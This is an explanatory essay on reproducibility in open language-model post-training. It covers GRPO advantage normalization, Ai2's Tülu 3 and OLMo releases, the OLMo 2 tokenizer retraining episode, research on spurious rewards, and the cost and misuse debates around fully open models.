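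The team trained four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in one open-source framework. The models had 4 or 8 billion parameters, and each size came in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, which had already gone through post-training. The team trained them on 5,000 easy, 5,000 medium or 5,000 hard problems and measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. They started from PPO's loss without a value model.

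One dispute is over how to turn rewards into advantages. GRPO takes several answers to the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight answers are right and earn 1, and the eighth earns 0. The average is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.6. If four answers are right and four wrong, each wrong answer gets −1. GRPO thus gives the largest advantages, positive or negative, to the rare answer that differs from the rest on problems the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

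Liu and colleagues found that dividing by a standard deviation could destabilize training on easy problems, where most answers soon earned the same reward. On hard problems it made little difference. They got more reliable results by taking the average from one problem's answers and the standard deviation from the whole batch:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{group}}(r)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(r)}$$

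If the standard deviation for the batch is 0.5, the lone wrong answer in the example gets −1.75.

The effects of other techniques depended on the model. Giving every token equal weight in the loss helped the 8-billion-parameter base model, but its aligned counterpart usually did better when each answer had equal weight. Raising PPO's upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 helped aligned models, while base models gained little or got worse. The smaller aligned model did best with a limit of 1.32, the highest value tested, and the larger one with 1.28.

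The problem of models not stopping also returned. As the aligned models trained, a growing share of their over-long answers repeated endlessly. Excluding answers that hit the length limit from the training signal reduced that share. This filter clearly helped with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, but helped less at 20,000.

The main finding is that most of these techniques work only under particular conditions. For base models, Liu and colleagues combined the mixed normalization with equal weight for every token and called the result Lite PPO. It outperformed GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO, which has five added techniques.

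The study is good evidence that choices within an algorithm still affect results, but it only partly supports Huang's point about omissions, because it examines named techniques that their inventors had published and promoted. The evidence is also narrow, since all four models belong to one family, and the authors warn that others may behave differently. The published settings list only one seed, which is a weakness because the 2024 paper had already shown that 1B runs can succeed or fail by chance.

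Liu and colleagues, including Huang, ended by asking companies to disclose more implementation details in their technical reports, because closed models make it hard to compare model families.

A published technique can change when it is implemented in software. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives settings for GRPO with batch-level scaling and a token-level loss, the two components of Lite PPO. According to the documentation, when the program splits a large batch into pieces to save memory, it averages the loss over the tokens in each piece rather than over the whole batch. A token in a piece with short answers then counts for more than one in a piece with long answers, although a token-level loss is meant to weight all tokens equally.

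## Fully open models and a recipe that gave different results

In the two OpenAI projects, Huang tried to follow another laboratory's recipe from outside. At Ai2 he helped write recipes for others to follow, and around the end of 2024 his team had trouble repeating one of them.

### What Ai2 released

Tülu 3, from November 2024, is a post-training recipe that uses SFT on curated prompts, then DPO, then RLVR. Ai2 published the weights, datasets, training code, tools for preparing data and testing models, and a detailed report. But the team applied the recipe to Llama 3.1, whose training data Meta has not released, so Ai2's model card *OLMo 2 1124 13B SFT* groups Tülu 3 8B with the open-weight models rather than the fully open ones.

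Ai2 trained the OLMo 2 base models itself, with 7 and 13 billion parameters in November 2024 and 32 billion in March 2025, and put them through the Tülu 3 stages. Ai2's announcement of the largest model, *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), defines a fully open model as one whose data, code, weights and details are all freely available. Huang is eighth in the OLMo 2 author list.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, December 2025) describes a release of the whole "model flow", which it defines as every stage, checkpoint, data point and piece of software behind the models. It lists Huang as a contributor but not a core one, and he has since moved to Periodic Labs.

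| Layer | What Ai2 publishes | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Finished models | How the model behaves |
| Data | Text for each training stage, including preferred and rejected answers | Whether test questions leaked into training, and which examples taught a behavior |
| Code and settings | Training and evaluation programs | Choices that a paper leaves out |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies saved during training | When a behavior appeared |

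Readers can find details in the code that Huang had to guess when he rebuilt OpenAI's summarizer. For example, OLMo 2's settings include a penalty of −10 for an answer without an end-of-text token. A reader can check the code to see whether the program subtracts 10 from the score or replaces the score with −10.

Access to the training data can help readers interpret a good score. In May 2025 Huang reported that OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model had beaten a Qwen model by almost 26 points on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions. The team investigated the gap and found that its model was good at instructions such as writing without a comma. The first round of RLVR had used a public dataset that included prompts with constraints, so the lead may partly come from practice at one kind of task.

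Researchers working with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used Olmo's preference data to trace why preference training had made the model handle harmful requests worse. According to Ai2, they also found an effect nobody would have thought to test for: the training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ekdeep Singh Lubana, a co-author of the work, credited the findings to access to the individual chosen and rejected responses, which a release of weights alone would not have provided.

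A post that Ivison (2025) shared on 17 March credits Huang and Hamish Ivison with uploading intermediate checkpoints for the three larger OLMo 2 models and several versions of Tülu 3. It urges researchers to study how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, a reason for releasing checkpoints that Huang's own announcements left out. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Ai2 saved a checkpoint every 20 training steps.

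### Retraining OLMo 2

The problem began with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Many tokenizers first split text into rough chunks, for instance at spaces and punctuation, and then split each chunk into tokens. The first step is called pre-tokenization. Two programs that pre-tokenize differently can produce different tokens from the same sentence, even with the same vocabulary.

After releasing OLMo 2, Ai2 found that its post-trained models used different pre-tokenization from the base models. Ai2's *OLMo 2 Preview Post-trained Models* attributes the mismatch to a tokenizer that did not use Hugging Face's "fast" version. Like the padding errors of 2023, the mismatch did not stop the software from running.

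In a thread on 6 January 2025, Huang wrote that there was no easy way around the fault. A test had shown that average performance dropped by about half a point, with lower scores on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of math problems. The team decided to retrain the models with the correct tokenizer.

A half-point difference in this kind of average is weak evidence. The Ai2 card lists an average of 62.0 across ten benchmarks for the final 13B model, while Ai2 has elsewhere published 62.4 for the same model. Nine of the ten scores are identical, but the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning questions, is 58.8 in one place and 63.0 in the other, presumably because someone ran or graded the test differently.

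Huang wrote that retraining with "the exact recipe" at first produced worse models "for some reason", and that the drop appeared after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The team then did what he jokingly called "the mysterious technique: more hyperparameter tuning". The second attempt produced better models, with much higher IFEval scores, but the 13B model's GSM8K and MATH scores were still low.

Huang responded by training the model further on its weak subjects. The first RLVR run had used a mix of GSM8K problems, MATH problems and prompts with constraints. The team took the checkpoint with the best average score, as Huang remembered it, and trained it first on only GSM8K, then on only MATH. Over the three runs, GSM8K accuracy rose from 82.3% after DPO to 87.4%, and MATH accuracy from 35.2% to 39.2%. The 7B model needed only one RLVR run, which Huang described as "quite peaceful".

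Huang wrote that he planned to control the KL in the GSM8K run with a higher β, meaning a heavier KL penalty. But in the settings Ai2 published, β is 0.03 for that run, the second, and 0.1 for the first and third. Either the plan changed or one of the two records is wrong.

### Same result, different process

Huang concluded that modern training feels "result-reproducible" but not "process-reproducible". He didn't define the terms, but it's fairly clear from the thread that he meant a team can reach similar scores again by continuing to make adjustments, but not reliably by repeating the same steps.

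One likely reason is that developers keep the best of several runs. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the models with Huang, wrote when OLMo 2 came out that reinforcement learning is unstable and often needs several seeds. Keshwani's *Language Models Notes* quotes him recalling that he had about half the final gains from that stage one night and woke to a few extra points because more seeds had run for longer. Suppose a team trains four models that differ only in their seeds and releases the best. A fifth run with the same settings has a one-in-five chance of beating it, so the rerun will usually look like a failure even when nothing has gone wrong.

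Selection can't fully explain the lower scores, since they had also dropped after SFT and DPO, which Lambert considered much more predictable. The rerun was also not an exact repeat, because the team had corrected the tokenizer. Settings that suited the old tokenizer may have worked less well with the new one. So although Huang is an experienced developer and the result surprised him, his thread does not report a controlled test of reproducibility.

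The OLMo 2 episode still weakens the simplest version of Huang's argument. Ai2's team had the code, the data, the machines and the people who had written the recipe, and still got worse models on the first try. A published recipe may be necessary for reproducing a result but not sufficient. Wolfe writes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that Ai2's code allows others to reproduce Olmo 3's checkpoints exactly. Wolfe was discussing the initial training, and the OLMo 2 episode gives reason to doubt that the same is true of post-training.

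The episode also suggests that a fuller recipe would include the range of scores across seeds, the settings that failed and the rule for choosing a winner. Ai2 supplied part of this for OLMo 2, reporting that it had tried four values of β for RLVR, with one or four seeds. It also left the faulty models online, with "-preview" added to their names, so outsiders can compare them with the replacements.

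Huang handled a later change more carefully. In February 2025 he announced Tülu 3.1, which replaced PPO with GRPO and scored considerably higher on both sets of math problems. He pointed out that the new model had also trained for longer, which might account for part of the gain. To isolate the effect of the algorithm, he ran both on the same MATH dataset with almost identical settings, and GRPO still performed better.

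### Rewards that carry no information

Open models also let researchers test whether a method works for the reason its developers think it does. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how much RLVR depends on a correct reward. The researchers trained models with GRPO on one set of math problems and changed only the reward rule. They tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The first model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-focused model from Alibaba that many researchers used for such experiments.

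| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each answer had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

On Qwen, random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. But both OLMo 2 models that Shao and colleagues tried, the 7B base model and its SFT successor, stayed roughly flat under the spurious rewards and improved substantially only when the reward tracked the right answer. Llama models also gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. A researcher who had tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily have credited it with gains that random rewards would also have produced.

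Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often worked through problems in Python code, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% or more, even with random rewards. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added only about 8 points to overall accuracy, and a rise to 100% about 12, so the answers must have improved in some other way too.

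In a February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues now attribute the effect to the clipping that GRPO shares with PPO. If clipping sets an upper limit of 1.2 times a token's old probability, a token at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never reaches it because 1.08 is above the maximum probability of 1. Random rewards push both tokens up and down, but the limit restricts the rare one more, so training can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

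*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, compares the clipping theory with two rival explanations from other researchers. The first is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the random-reward gains largely disappeared. The second explanation is that random rewards harm stronger models less, because fewer of their wrong answers are rewarded by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against the first explanation on the grounds that the problems it used for training do not appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but this does not show that the test problems were also new to Qwen.

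The dispute shows that outsiders can learn much more from open data than from open weights. Shao and colleagues needed only the weights to find the effect in Qwen. But Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, so researchers had to check whether it included the test by probing what the model had memorized. With OLMo, they could search the training data directly. Ettinger and colleagues cite the problem of undisclosed data as a reason for releasing Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The team checked the training prompts for overlap with the data used in earlier training.

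Work on intermediate checkpoints has since complicated the OLMo result. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints of the 7B OLMo 2, one from the end of its general training and one from 5 billion tokens later, shortly after Ai2 had switched to a more selective mix of data. In 16 paired runs, both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written those answers, it gained an average of 0.6 points on new arithmetic problems, and the later one gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7.

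So random rewards can help an OLMo model, at least on arithmetic. Results varied widely between runs, and one run took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80%. Mao and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on abilities the model has acquired but does not yet use reliably. The data mix that Ai2 introduced between the two checkpoints was about one-fifth mathematics, which is an obvious candidate for the source of those abilities, though the experiment did not isolate its effect. Nobody outside Ai2 could have run the comparison without public checkpoints from before and after the change in data.

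*Spurious Rewards* is not a fully external check on Ai2's work. Huang was not an author, but four of its fourteen authors, including Lambert, had Ai2 affiliations. It has also drawn criticism over measurement. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu put it first in a list of papers whose reported scores they compared with official or standardized results, and they argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the same model given a few worked examples. In the instructions for their code, Shao and colleagues warn that even with randomness turned off, reproducing the scores exactly requires the same type of graphics processor.

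### Cost and misuse

Few groups can afford to rerun a project like Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32B thinking model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Post-training accounted for about nine of those days, which would cost around $440,000 if it used the whole cluster. The team ran each post-training stage several times to try different settings. The $2.75 million excludes the research that led to the final recipe.

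Ai2 has run into this limit itself. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3 & Olmo Hybrid*, a set of notes for people reproducing the models, the team built a statement of the model's identity into the prompt format for the 7B thinking model but later decided against doing so for the 32B. It could not afford to retrain the 7B model to match, so it documented the inconsistency rather than paying to correct it as it had with OLMo 2.

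Advocates of open models reply that outsiders rarely need to repeat the whole process. They can start from a released checkpoint and rerun one stage, or use the smaller samples of training text that Ettinger and colleagues published for people with less computing power. Mao and colleagues worked this way. In a March 2026 talk, *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, Heineman listed other uses of fully open models, including tracing behavior to training data and studying how models acquire and forget knowledge. This is a good reply for research on particular questions, but it doesn't help someone who wants to confirm that the full recipe yields the reported model. The OLMo 2 episode suggests that even running the full recipe once might not settle that question.

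The other objection is misuse, since people who download a model's weights can train away its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Ai2 concedes part of this, warning in its model card that the OLMo 2 models have had limited safety training and lack the automatic filtering of a service like ChatGPT. They can produce problematic outputs, especially when a user asks for them. The Goodfire work supports a partial reply, that open data helps outsiders find and repair safety faults, but those repairs don't stop people who want to misuse the model.

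Huang does not address either objection in his posts about these models. For the 2024 reproduction, he chose to work with short summaries and released checkpoints, which reduced the compute needed to check the work, but he has not argued that this solves the problem for models the size of Olmo 3. He has offered no comparable response on misuse.

### Open recipes in 2026

The most complete post-training recipes still come from a few developers. Besides Ai2's models, Ettinger and colleagues count Stanford's Marin, the Swiss project Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 as fully open. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes Olmo 3's recipe as an update of Tülu 3 for reasoning, so the three stages Huang worked on in 2024 remain its core.

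Most other open releases consist of weights and a technical report. Alibaba published the finished Qwen 3 32B but not its base model, so outsiders can't repeat the post-training from the same starting point. Companies that sell access to closed models release neither weights nor data.

A fully open model achieved competitive results at this size. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.9% for Qwen 3 32B, but trailed it on the programming test LiveCodeBench, 83.3% to 90.2%. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* argues that such parity is crucial because fully open models have to be more than copies of systems released six to twelve months earlier.

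Even the open recipes contain choices that nobody has properly studied. RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, a set of teaching slides that uses Olmo 3 as its example, lists how to mix prompts from different sources, side effects of a bias toward longer answers, and models that introduce themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. An outsider can see what Ai2 chose in each case but not necessarily why it worked.

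Continued funding is also uncertain. In November, Lambert (2026) called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive a major setback for open models in the United States. Nvidia has a commercial reason to support such models, since it does not want to depend on a few large customers that could design their own chips. But Lambert expected the company to have more trouble organizing that support under new leadership.
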